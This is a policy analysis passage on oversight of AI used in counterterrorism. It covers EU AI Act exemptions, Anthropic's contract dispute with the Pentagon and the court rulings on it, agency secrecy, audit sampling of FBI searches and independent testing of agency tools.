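The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. If an intelligence service lends a program to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. The Act also bans companies and police forces from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its gallery. The ban would not cover an intelligence service that did the same solely for national security. Since police forces and intelligence services both investigate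 terrorism, the Act could cover a search in a police investigation but not the same search in an intelligence investigation.

The Act also requires police forces to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, in a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access. A government could in principle keep a similar register for its intelligence services and give their overseer access to it.

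The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar exemption for national security. The UN General Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, which dates from 2006, came up for review in 2026. That March, as the negotiations approached, Just Security published *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable For Their Use of AI?* The strategy is poorly suited to holding states accountable, because it is a non-binding resolution and gives no inspector the right to enter an agency. Strong wording on AI would mainly help campaigners and courts by giving them a standard to quote, while weak wording could do harm if governments cited it as approval for untested tools.

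### Conditions set by a supplier

Agencies buy much of their AI, so a company can limit its use by writing conditions into the contract. Deeks suggested in a 2020 article that technology companies could act as "secrecy surrogates", checking the government on behalf of a public that can't see what it is doing.

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance condition matters for counterterrorism because the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency both belong to the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his officials to put the right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts. When Anthropic would not drop its conditions, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

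The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Its strongest argument is about reliability. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, describes it as a right not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

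Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that existing law does not settle the matter. He supported using AI for foreign intelligence, but pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He was right about the gap in the law, because "any lawful use" would include analysing those records. The condition would therefore have forbidden something that Congress has so far failed to ban.

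Two courts have reached different results on designations of Anthropic made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

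On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also says he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

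Whoever wins, a supplier's conditions are a weak check on surveillance. The agency can buy from another company. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, though it said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. A company usually can't see what analysts type into a model on a classified network, so it may never learn that they have broken its terms. The public heard about Anthropic's conditions only because of the dispute. If the label survives in court, other companies will be more hesitant to refuse a request, a danger that Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes from Anthropic's petition.

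Agencies could make more use of contracts to strengthen oversight. LexisNexis can keep its list of databases from the FBI because the FBI accepts that. An agency could refuse to buy any system unless the vendor let overseers test it and told them where its data came from. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, and such contract terms would be one way to shift some of that liability back.

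### The agencies' case for secrecy

Agencies have good reasons not to publish everything, mainly that terrorists would adapt. If an agency announced that it flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket, plotters would buy return tickets with a card. Publishing thresholds, data sources or the names of some tools would carry the same risk.

Learning that a program wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of passengers would not show a plotter how to avoid it. The European Commission has published the share of air passengers that software flagged and the share that officers passed on. The miss rate is more sensitive, since a group might take more risks if it knew that a program missed half of all plotters. An agency could give that figure to its overseer without making it public.

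Agencies also have to protect informants and foreign partners, who may share material on condition that nobody else sees it. This is a reason to let inspectors work inside the agencies. New Zealand has tried this with AI. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security included a review of the agencies' AI tools in its 2023/24 work programme. The office first published a paper on the rules and on what was publicly known, and planned to follow it with a report on what the agencies were doing.

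The FBI could log its searches on its own computers, where its objection to letting vendors store them wouldn't apply. The log could record the terms and reason for each search without the results, and overseers could read it there.

The most practical objection is that audits take staff time, as officials' complaints about Section 702 audits show. Sampling would reduce the load. If an auditor read a random sample of 400 of the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025 and found 98.5 per cent of them proper, she would know the true rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. At 20 minutes per search, the review would take one person less than a month.

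A random sample can easily miss rare abuses, though. If ten of those searches were attempts to dig up information on a politician, a sample of 400 would have only a 43 per cent chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore read all 839 of that year's "sensitive" searches and sample the rest.

Testers can also publish their results while keeping the test materials secret. In its face recognition tests, NIST runs each company's program on photographs that the company has never seen. It publishes the error rates but not the photographs or the software. A laboratory with security clearance could do the same for the agencies, using old case files, intercepted messages that fluent speakers have translated, and pairs of records known to belong to the same person or to different people. The laboratory could repeat the tests whenever a vendor changed its model.

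Laboratory testing would work well for programs that match records and faces or translate, and fairly well for those that summarize. Programs that score people are harder to test, because the laboratory would have no more known plotters to test them on than the agency does. It could report their false alarms but not the share of plotters they miss.
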